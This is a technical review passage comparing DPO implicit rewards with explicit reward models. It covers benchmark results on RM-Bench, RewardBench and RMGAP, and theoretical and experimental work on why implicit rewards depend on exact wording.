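The implicit reward outscores the explicit reward model on all four datasets, by 3.8 points on average. Without the reference model, the same policies average 50.1%, which is chance, so they need it to rank well. *RM-Bench* suggests that the reference model is the reason for the implicit reward's lead, but the drop to chance doesn't explain why the implicit reward beats an explicit model, which has no reference model.

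The full leaderboard looks different because it also includes models trained on other data. Explicit reward models take the first 13 places, and the best DPO model comes 14th. These are its DPO rows.

| DPO model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 78.9 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 85.4 | 63.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, HH-RLHF | 53.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 76.5 | 62.1 |
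| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | 69.5 | 61.1 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, StackExchange | 79.5 | 63.0 | 37.2 | 69.0 | 59.9 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 69.1 | 63.5 | 46.6 | 65.2 | 59.7 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, Nectar | 86.7 | 64.3 | 25.4 | 73.8 | 58.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, Chatbot Arena | 82.8 | 60.2 | 29.5 | 62.3 | 57.5 |

The DPO models' accuracy on hard pairs ranges from 25% to 70%, so DPO training does not by itself prevent style from affecting the score. Two models are more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, which means they give higher scores to short, plain answers. The top explicit reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, gets 46.6% on hard pairs and 95.7% on safety.

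The safety column averages two opposite skills, which hides some serious failures. The policy trained on Chatbot Arena gets 90.0% on requests that only sound dangerous but 34.5% on harmful ones, where it scores the harmful answer above the refusal about two times in three. The HH-RLHF policy tends to score refusals higher, with 94.5% on harmful requests and 58.5% on harmless ones. The matched explicit models differ in the same direction on harmful requests, with 47.3% for Chatbot Arena and 89.0% for HH-RLHF. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the preference data.

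### Testing the explanations

Lin and colleagues used HH-RLHF and Arena data for training, as did *RM-Bench*, so the choice of dataset cannot explain the disagreement. *RM-Bench*'s detailed results help assess some of the other possible explanations. The next table shows the implicit reward's accuracy minus that of the matched explicit model, in percentage points.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
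|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | −15.6 | +1.6 | +19.9 | +10.5 | −3.2 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| StackExchange | −7.2 | +2.7 | +13.5 | +7.6 | −1.1 | +2.3 | +3.1 |
| Nectar | +25.2 | +8.8 | −20.0 | +10.2 | +4.6 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | −4.2 | +6.0 | +14.0 | +13.4 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +5.8 |

**Style.** The implicit reward still leads on RM-Bench when both responses have the same style, so its advantage doesn't come only from the benchmark penalising a preference for long, formatted answers. On these normal pairs, it leads on all four datasets, by 4.8 points on average, and by 6 to 22 points on the chat pairs alone. Style strongly affects the hard and easy columns, but its effects there largely cancel in the average. On Nectar, the implicit reward is the more style-driven of the two.

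The implicit reward can also be biased by length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found little or no correlation between implicit reward and length on familiar data. On unfamiliar answers, which the policies themselves had written, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward.

All 16 of the matched maths and code accuracies lie between 47.8% and 54.3%, so half of each model's average comes from tasks on which it is close to guessing. This makes the gap between the averages smaller than the gap in chat, but it did not create the implicit reward's lead. About 70% of that lead comes from chat, where the implicit reward is ahead by 10 points on average. Chat is also the smallest domain, with 183 prompts, so the result depends on a small sample.

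**Model size.** Lin and colleagues used models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, while the Tulu models have 13 billion. The explicit model's lead on unfamiliar data shrinks from 3.7 points with Gemma-2B to 1.4 with Gemma-7B, which would fit a reversal at larger sizes, but the lead is 3.2 points with Mistral-7B. Neither study tested small and large models on the same pairs, so size remains a possible explanation.

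**Training settings and chance**

Lin and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on UltraFeedback's validation pairs and used them for every dataset. The best learning rate was five times higher for the explicit model, so the identical settings in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* may have put one model at a disadvantage. The best DPO setting also used two passes over the data, while the explicit model used one. A second pass could raise accuracy on pairs similar to the training data and lower it on unfamiliar pairs, which the published sweep doesn't cover. *RM-Bench* evaluated existing models, with a single training run for each. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds reached 3.7 points in one case, so the two-point lead on HH-RLHF could easily be due to chance. Four wins out of four are harder to attribute to chance, but neither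 study rules out an effect of training settings.

The way RM-Bench builds its chat pairs may matter too, because its bad chat answers are copies of good ones with an error inserted. Where two responses begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both log-ratios and cancel, so the margin depends only on what follows the first difference. This may help the implicit reward detect a small edit. It would also fit the lack of a clear lead in maths and code, where the two solutions come from separate attempts. Having one model write both responses is not enough to explain the chat result, because that was also true of the response-shift test, which the explicit model won. A direct test would compare the two scorers on edited pairs and independently written pairs about the same topics.

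### What followed

Razin and colleagues ran the next large matched comparison in 2025, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models ranked 75.2% of familiar pairs correctly and the implicit rewards 64.6%. The implicit rewards did better on maths and code, at 72.0% against 62.1%, so unfamiliar data does not always favour explicit models. Razin and colleagues attribute the explicit models' advantage elsewhere to the implicit reward's greater dependence on exact wording.

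These figures do not settle the 2024 dispute. RM-Bench's maths and code problems also differ from the chat preferences the models were trained on, yet the implicit reward gained little there. The new results also conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, whose Gemma-2B models, trained on the same dataset, scored 71.7% with the implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit model on RewardBench's reasoning tasks. Different training settings are a plausible cause. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Lin and colleagues' implicit rewards reached 75 to 82%, well above the 64.6% in the later study, while the two studies' explicit models scored much closer together.

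Razin and colleagues also tested implicit rewards defined without a reference model, and these did not explain the gap either. This result is compatible with the collapse on RM-Bench, where the policies were trained with a reference model but scored without one.

A workshop paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, places the weakness in the step that produces probabilities. A language model first computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The log-softmax then turns each logit into a log-probability:

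log π(token) = logit(token) − log Σ exp(logit(v)), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Because of the second term, raising one token's probability must lower the probability of others. According to the paper, large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning through this step inefficient, and DPO needs a larger model to fit the same preferences. The paper reports that removing the log-softmax from the reward formula makes the implicit reward model more effective.

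Without the log-softmax, the score is no longer a ratio of probabilities, so the proof that a DPO policy is optimal for its own score no longer applies. The resulting reward model still works at the level of individual tokens, but it is not a by-product of training an ordinary chat model.

The paper also argues that DPO generalises less well because it learns to generate good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this idea on a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is much harder to find than to check. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward model, although its policy could not produce any correct routes. A model can evidently learn to recognise good answers without learning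 to generate them, at least on this artificial task.

Work published in 2026 has mostly shifted to theory. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, analyzes the case where no policy the network can represent has a log-ratio matching the true reward. DPO then learns an approximation that can reverse the order of preferences and depends heavily on which pairs are in the training data. That sensitivity would be consistent with conclusions changing between datasets, though the matched tests were not designed to detect it.

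Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with learning a reward model first in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (ICML 2026). They find that, with unlimited data, learning a reward first is at least as good if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal behaviour. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO is at least as good. These results concern the quality of the final policy, not ranking accuracy.

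Shi and colleagues' result for limited data is closer to the matched tests. They construct a task in which each response has d measurable features, only k of which affect its true reward. With n preference pairs, DPO's error in estimating the reward is at least of order d/n, while a separate reward learner can reduce the error to roughly (k log d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are 1,000/n and about 69/n, ignoring constants. The reward learner gets this benefit only if its training limits the number of features it can use, which ordinary reward-model training does not do.

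In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the explicit reward model's lead over the implicit reward on unfamiliar data was smallest after training on the smallest dataset. The lead averaged 2.0 points after training on Arena's 22,000 pairs, 3.8 on HH-RLHF's 115,000 and 2.6 on UltraFeedback's 340,000. If a shortage of data were the main cause of the implicit reward's weakness, the lead should have been largest with Arena. However, the datasets also differ in subject and in who labelled them, so a proper test would train both methods on samples of different sizes from a single dataset.

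## Why the score depends on exact wording

Razin and colleagues attribute much of the gap in accuracy on new text to the implicit reward's use of individual token probabilities. They argue that the score depends heavily on the particular words in the chosen and rejected answers, so it can misjudge an answer that makes the same point in other words. They first addressed an older explanation, that the gap arises because the policy acts as both judge and writer.

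### The case that writing is the harder job

The ICML workshop paper discussed earlier attributed DPO's weakness to the difficulty of learning to write good responses. Learning to score responses is tied to learning to write them, because raising the implicit reward of a response always makes the policy more likely to write it. The policy might therefore need more data than an explicit reward model to reach the same accuracy.

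Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give a detailed version of this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They mainly ask why classic RLHF, which trains an explicit reward model first, tends to produce better policies than DPO from the same data, even though the reward model cannot contain any information about human preferences that the data lacks. They prove that if policies and reward models can express the same set of scores, and optimisation is perfect, both methods end at the same policy.

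In practice the results differ. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports a summarisation experiment with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. The figure was 56.1% for a second policy that had the same starting model, loss and number of training steps, but learned from freshly generated summaries ranked by an explicit reward model.

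The proposed reason is that a policy writes one token at a time, so its choice of each token has to reflect everything that could follow. In reinforcement learning, the soft Q-function expresses this:

Q(prefix, token) = log Σ exp(r(y)), summed over all complete responses y that begin with that prefix and token

A softmax turns Q into token probabilities, but computing Q from the reward r is a hard planning problem. Swamy and colleagues conclude that DPO has to learn the more complicated function, Q, because it fits a policy directly, while an explicit reward model can learn the simpler function, r, from fewer examples.

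Of the scorers they compared, explicit reward models were the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by models that used the policy's log-probability with no reference model, and then by DPO's log-ratio. The order was the same when each scorer picked the best of many generated summaries. An explicit reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

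Two more experiments removed the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. One cut the summaries to two words, which left almost nothing to plan. The other scored summaries by their word overlap with a human reference summary, so a judge would need to know the reference, and a writer who knew it could copy it. The benefit of training with an explicit reward model shrank to about one percentage point in the first experiment and disappeared in the second. These results support the explanation for policies, but they are weaker evidence about scorers because the experiments measured the quality of generated text, not ranking accuracy.

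### Judging without writing

Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing responses may explain differences between policies, but they reject it as the reason for differences in ranking accuracy. The log-ratio measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to its starting value, so a response can score highly even if the model is still very unlikely to write it.

Their first theorem makes this precise. They call a scorer a verifier with margin δ if it places every correct response at least δ above every incorrect response to the same prompt. An implicit reward can meet this standard even if, for every prompt x,

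π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) · exp(δ/β)

where π(correct | x) is the total probability of all correct responses. The proof constructs such a policy. It multiplies the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), leaves the incorrect ones alone, and divides everything by the new total, Z. Correct responses then score δ − β log Z and incorrect ones −β log Z, so the gap is exactly δ. Since Z is greater than 1, no response gains more than the factor exp(δ/β).

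With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, that factor is about 20. A reference model that solves a problem once in a million attempts could become a perfect verifier while still solving it at most 20 times in a million. A corollary extends this to prompts of growing length. A model is an efficient generator if its chance of a correct answer falls no faster than polynomially with prompt length. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, the policy can become a verifier and still not generate efficiently. The factor can be enormous when β is small and the margin is large, but correct ranking needs only a margin above zero.

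The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. To test whether it would, Razin and colleagues used the route-finding puzzle mentioned earlier, whose solutions are called Hamiltonian cycles. They generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks of ten points each. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed a valid cycle, and the rejected response in an order that did not. They trained both kinds of scorer from Pythia-1B.

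The explicit model and the implicit reward both ranked every training pair correctly. On the test networks, their accuracies were 0.980 and 0.993, respectively. The policy wrote no valid routes, but it had only one attempt per network, so its true success rate may be slightly above zero. Random guessing would also fail almost every time, because only 20 of the 3.6 million possible orderings of ten points produce any particular cycle. Experiments with 8 and 12 points gave similar results.

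This disproves the strong form of the older explanation, in which a policy must learn to write correct answers before its log-ratio can be used to identify them. Swamy and colleagues make a weaker claim, about how much data learning takes. Neither the theorem nor one artificial puzzle rules out that an implicit reward needs more examples on ordinary text.

### What one training step does to other answers

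Razin and colleagues derive the alternative explanation by working out how a training step on one preference pair changes the score of a response outside that pair. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and a final layer converts this into a score or token probabilities. In the main derivation, they hold the representations fixed and train only the final layer.

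For an explicit reward model, one step changes the score of a new response by

Δr(new) = η · g · ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and g = σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), which is large when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. Each h is the representation of a prompt and a whole response. Angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two representations point in the same direction. The new response's reward rises if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Its wording affects this change only through its representation, and representations are known to capture meaning, so the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response should usually rise too.

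The implicit reward has a more complicated update, because its final layer holds a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary. For a small learning rate, the change is approximately

Δr(new) ≈ η · g · β² · [ Σ ρ(a, b⁺) · ⟨h_a, h_b⁺⟩ − Σ ρ(a, b⁻) · ⟨h_a, h_b⁻⟩ ]

The sums pair each token a of the new response with each token b⁺ of the chosen response and each token b⁻ of the rejected one. Each h now represents the text before the token in question, which is its context. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves:

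ρ(a, b) = 1[a = b] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + Σ π(v | context of a) · π(v | context of b)

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and the last sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. When the tokens match, ρ is positive and similar contexts raise the new response's score, much as in an explicit model. When they differ, ρ can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is generally true of synonyms. A negative ρ reverses the effect of similarity, so a paraphrase can score lower because it resembles the chosen answer.

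For example, suppose the policy answers a question with one of four tokens, and a training step on the same question has "yes" as the preferred answer and "no" as the rejected one. The step's net effect is ρ with "yes" minus ρ with "no".

| Token | Probability | ρ with "yes" | ρ with "no" | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | +0.36 | −0.24 | +0.60 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
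| no | 0.1 | −0.24 | +1.16 | −1.40 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.24 | +0.16 | −0.40 |

"Certainly" means the same as the preferred answer, yet the training step lowers its score by exactly as much as the score of "nope", so the step does nothing to separate the two. In longer responses, the contexts differ and the terms no longer balance exactly, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer can fall more than that of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

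### Words that never appeared in training

The second theorem is based on the balance between "certainly" and "nope". It assumes that representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both kinds of scorer can rank the whole training set correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. It applies to test pairs whose responses are single tokens that no training response used.

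Under these conditions, both scorers reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at 0.5 however long training lasts. Training changes the final layer's vectors only for tokens that appear as chosen or rejected responses. Tokens that don't appear in those responses keep their original vectors, so the gap between the implicit rewards of any two of them stays at zero. Every test pair is therefore a tie, which counts as half a success.

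The explicit model can do better only if the representations are well organised. The max-margin separator is the final layer with the smallest weights among those that separate every training pair by at least 1. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that this separator ranks correctly. The theorem would guarantee nothing if the original language model did not represent agreement and disagreement differently.

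These assumptions are very restrictive. Real training changes the representations, and most common tokens appear somewhere in a large dataset of long responses. Razin and colleagues note that letting the representations change adds terms to the update that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. They rely on experiments to show that those terms do not cancel the effect.

Im and Li (2025) proved that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training. A filter built to recognise a stock refusal might therefore work on new requests but fail when a model refuses in different words.

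### Accuracy close to zero on paraphrases

Razin and colleagues tested this directly with statements from the Persona dataset, in which a model is asked whether it agrees with each statement. They used 80 statements for training and 40 for testing, and wrote the responses by hand. The four chosen responses expressed agreement, for example "A truthful reply is yes", and the four rejected ones expressed disagreement, for example "My judgement: never". The paraphrases included "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. This time they trained the whole network, using four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with three random seeds each.

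| Responses | Prompts | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.000 | 0.019 |

The implicit reward ranked answers to new statements perfectly as long as the answers kept their wording. With paraphrased answers, it ranked about 98% of pairs in the wrong order. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference.

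An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than the 0.5 in the theorem, so ties cannot explain it. Something pushed the score towards disagreement. The choice of phrases may be part of the reason. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", and the only training responses that begin with "My" were rejected ones. The paraphrases of disagreement begin with "I", which started no training response. If training lowered the score of responses that begin with "My", the score would tend to rank these pairs backwards.

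That would still clearly show that the score depends on wording, but it would make the exact figure less informative. The test used only two paraphrases of each kind, so a bias for or against a few words could affect nearly every pair. Other phrases might have given an accuracy nearer to 0.5, or even above it. The experiment is good evidence that the score can reverse when the wording changes, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in ordinary text.

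### Tests on chat and maths

The six models in the larger comparison came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of maths problems with right and wrong solutions.

They then tested each scorer on two types of change. A token-level shift changes the wording but keeps the meaning. For the chat scorers, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that changed the meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400 as possibly invalid. A domain shift changes the subject or task, here from chat to maths and code, or from maths to chat and code.

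The table gives average accuracy and the average size of the gap between the two responses' scores. Because the two methods use different scales, the researchers divided each gap by the standard deviation of all scores on that test set.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy: explicit | Accuracy: implicit | Gap: explicit | Gap: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 | 1.014 | 0.813 |
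| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 | 1.667 | 1.035 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.755 | 0.604 |

As the theory predicts, the explicit reward model outperforms the implicit one under both token-level shifts but not under domain shifts. On paraphrased chat responses, it did better in all 18 comparisons, one for each combination of model and seed. The accuracies on individual test sets are more mixed.

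| Test set | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.487 | 0.475 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.475 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.485 | 0.462 |
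| RewardBench maths | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.604 | 0.740 |

Paraphrasing lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and the implicit reward's by almost the same amount, 6.7. Translation into French lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 3.0. The implicit reward is less accurate than the explicit model after a change of wording, but in the chat experiment it was already 10.6 points behind before the change, and the gap then shrank to an average of 6.3. Razin and colleagues respond that held-out UltraFeedback pairs already amount to a mild token-level shift, since they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. That is plausible, but then the chat results don't distinguish sensitivity to wording from a general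 weakness on new answers.

The French result also shows that the implicit reward does not depend on wording alone. A French answer shares few words with English training data, yet accuracy was still 0.616. Translation preserves length, numbers, names and formatting, and may preserve some of the meaning.

The strongest support comes from maths, where the explicit model and the implicit reward both reached 97% on held-out RewardMATH problems after training on that dataset. On RewardBench's maths problems, the explicit model reached 98.8%, but the implicit reward was close to chance at 51.5%. After chat training, the implicit reward did better on those same RewardBench problems, with 73.7% against the explicit model's 51.3%. The two maths datasets may also differ in their problems and the sources of their solutions, so it is a simplification to describe the change between them as a change of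 wording.

The results under domain shift depend on a few test sets. After chat training, the implicit reward leads the explicit model by ten points, but most of that lead comes from RewardBench's maths problems, and the two tie on RewardMATH. After maths training, both score slightly below chance on every version of the chat data, and the implicit reward has the higher average only because of code. Code is the one domain where the implicit reward leads in both experiments, and the theory does not explain why.

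The explicit model's wider score gaps may be useful in reinforcement learning, because a policy learns little from a reward that barely distinguishes responses. But wider gaps don't indicate accuracy, because the calculation ignores which response scored higher, so a wrong ranking can add as much to the gap as a correct one. On RewardBench's maths problems, the chat-trained explicit model had a gap of 1.09 but ranked only 51.3% of pairs correctly.

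The wider gaps also cannot explain RLHF's advantage in the summarisation experiments. The revised *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that the policies in those experiments were trained only on which response ranked higher, not on the scores.

### Ruling out other causes

Both kinds of scorer ranked more than 99.3% of their training pairs correctly, so the difference cannot be due to a failure to learn the training data. For the chat setting, Razin and colleagues also repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with higher and lower learning rates and values of β, and found the same pattern.

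Another possibility is that the implicit reward performs worse because it uses the representation at every token, including points where the response is incomplete and its meaning unclear. But an explicit model built to test this, which averaged the representations at all tokens, behaved like an ordinary explicit model. Removing the reference model did not close the gap either.

The most informative check used a generative verifier, which gives the language model a question and an answer, prompts it to say whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. Like the implicit reward, this score comes from a softmax over tokens, but it does not depend on the probabilities of the answer's own words.

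The generative verifier scored 0.714 on UltraFeedback, 0.666 under token-level shift and 0.616 under domain shift, close to the explicit model's scores. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 0.918 on RewardBench's maths problems, against 0.515 for the implicit reward. It also ranked the Persona paraphrases perfectly. The softmax alone therefore doesn't cause the weakness, which seems to arise when the score depends on the probability of the response's own tokens.

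### Fitting the earlier results together

Lin and colleagues found the two methods about equal on familiar data, but here the explicit model led by more than ten points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The amount of training data is a likely reason. Lin and colleagues trained on 340,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 170 times as many as were used here, and went through them once or twice instead of five times. If the implicit reward relies on wording, a larger dataset should help it by covering more of the phrases that appear in the test pairs. Repeated passes over a small dataset should hurt it by reinforcing whatever words happen to distinguish those few pairs.

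The same reasoning would explain why parity did not hold on other datasets. It fits the response-shift test especially well, because only the answers were new in that test. It fits RM-Bench less well. The chat pairs in RM-Bench share most of their wording, but the theory gives no reason for the implicit reward to lead there.

Coverage cannot fully explain the gap between implicit and explicit reward models. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the two performed about equally well on familiar data after training on Arena's 22,000 pairs, but explicit models did better on summaries after training on nearly 93,000. An experiment that varied only the number of training pairs and tested each scorer on original and paraphrased answers would show how much of the gap more data can close.

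### Evidence and repairs from 2026

Later papers have mostly built on the finding without repeating the paraphrase test. *RMGAP* offers some independent support. The implicit reward of the Tulu 3 policy ranked 55.4% of the benchmark's pairs correctly, compared with 62.7% for the explicit reward model from the same family. When the scorers had to pick the best of several responses, the figures were 31.1% and 39.3%. This is a closer comparison than one between models from different developers, but the benchmark did not match the two models' training or isolate the effect of wording.

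Two proposals address a related weakness in scores for individual tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) attributes their poor generalisation to noise, because dividing credit among hundreds of tokens gives an unstable signal when the only label is whether the whole response succeeded. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) argues instead that training fits the score of complete responses, while users often apply it to unfinished ones. It proposes learning the value of partial responses directly. Under both proposals, the score still depends on the response's own tokens.

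A more direct remedy would be to add paraphrased copies of each preference pair to the training data. If the theory is right, this should help the implicit reward more than an explicit reward model, since it would give more words their own training signal. An operator can also run a simple check before deployment by rewording a sample of answers and counting how many rankings or filter decisions change.

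## Released models scored for quality and safety

Most people who want a scorer will download a chat model that someone else tuned with DPO, find its reference model and compute the log-ratio. Public benchmarks are the best guide to how well this works, because they show how often each model ranks the test pairs correctly. But the models differ in much more than the scoring method, so the benchmarks can't show why one model scores higher than another.

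Changing only the preference data can change a model's score substantially. Lambert and colleagues report that two versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B, alpha and beta, differ only in how their developers filtered that data. Alpha scored 74.3% on RewardBench's safety pairs and beta scored 61.0%. Lambert and colleagues connect this gap to the removal of refusals from the data.

### RewardBench as a historical record

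RewardBench dates from March 2024. Its published leaderboard, from a few months later, covers more than 80 models, all now old. The overall score is a weighted average of four main sections and a fifth, Prior Sets, which has half the weight of the others and consists of test data from older preference datasets. Chat Hard, one of the main sections, contains trick questions and pairs of responses that are close in quality. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of some of the leading open models.

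| Model | Type | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Explicit | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 79.3 | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | DPO | 77.4 | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
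| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | DPO | 74.0 | 81.6 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 49.5 |

The DPO policies are close to chance on Prior Sets, where the explicit models score over 70%. This difference accounts for much of the overall gap. On the four main sections alone, StableLM would average 81.0% and overtake RM-Mistral-7B, at 79.8%, but ArmoRM would still be far ahead at 90.8%.

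Some explicit models on the leaderboard had an advantage because they had trained on data from the same collections as Prior Sets, but the Starling models did well without such training. Implicit rewards averaged well above chance on similar sets in the matched tests by Lin and colleagues, so the log-ratio can work on such data. Something else about the released policies, such as their preference data, probably contributed to the poor results.

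Some DPO policies did better on certain trick questions. In one group of 134 pairs, the rejected response is a good answer to a similar but different question. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked 83.6% of these pairs correctly and SOLAR 80.6%, compared with 67.9% for ArmoRM and 31.3% for Starling-RM-34B. Zephyr-7B-Gemma, also a DPO policy, ranked only 44.0% correctly.

Larger policies were not reliably better scorers. The Tulu 2 policies improved from 71.7% at 7 billion parameters to 76.1% at 70 billion, but the Qwen1.5 policies scored 68.7% at 7 billion and 68.2% at 72 billion.

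### With and without the reference model

An appendix to the RewardBench paper compares the log-ratio with the reference-free score for 14 DPO policies. The averages cover the four main sections and don't exactly match those on the main leaderboard, so the differences between the two scores are more useful than the averages themselves. The last four columns show the change in percentage points when the reference model is left out.

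| Policy | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 78.6 | 65.6 | −10.9 | −10.5 | −31.0 | +0.6 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 76.1 | 61.3 | −12.0 | −20.9 | −32.1 | +5.7 |
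| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | 74.9 | 61.4 | −1.7 | −22.0 | −34.0 | +3.4 |
| Matter-0.1-7B | 72.7 | 59.6 | −5.9 | −23.3 | −23.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 72.2 | 64.1 | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 72.0 | 65.3 | +30.7 | −29.1 | −30.6 | +2.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 70.4 | 62.4 | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |
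| StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B | 70.2 | 60.2 | −16.2 | −9.7 | −16.9 | +3.1 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 69.7 | 60.0 | −6.1 | −13.7 | −25.3 | +6.1 |

Every DPO policy scores worse overall without its reference model, by 11.6 points on average. Safety scores fall most, by an average of 28 points, while reasoning scores rise by about 3. The difference may come from how similar the two responses in each pair are. Many reasoning pairs are two copies of a program that differ by a token or two, so length and phrasing are already almost equal and the reference model has little to correct. In safety pairs, the refusal and the compliant answer differ in nearly every word.

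The reference model also has to be the one used in training. When Lambert and colleagues used a similar but different base model as the reference, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. They note that some developers, such as those of the Qwen chat models, do not document which reference model they used. A mismatch might explain why those three policies do so much better on ordinary chat without a reference model, but it would not easily explain why they do so much worse on Chat Hard.

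### Newer tests: requested style and harmless changes

*RMGAP*, from May 2026, tests whether a scorer can recognise the kind of answer a user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and a matching prompt for each. In one item, a lawyer needs a precise definition of armed robbery, while the organiser of a safety workshop needs an explanation that will interest teenagers. The leading explicit reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranks 70.0% of pairs correctly. The only two DPO policies tested, Tulu 3 and Zephyr-7B-beta, get 55.4% and 54.5%.

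The two DPO results are close to those of a scorer that ignores the prompt. Such a scorer would put the four answers in the same order for all four prompts, so it would rank exactly 50% of pairs correctly and pick the best answer 25% of the time, not far below the Tulu policy's 31.1%.

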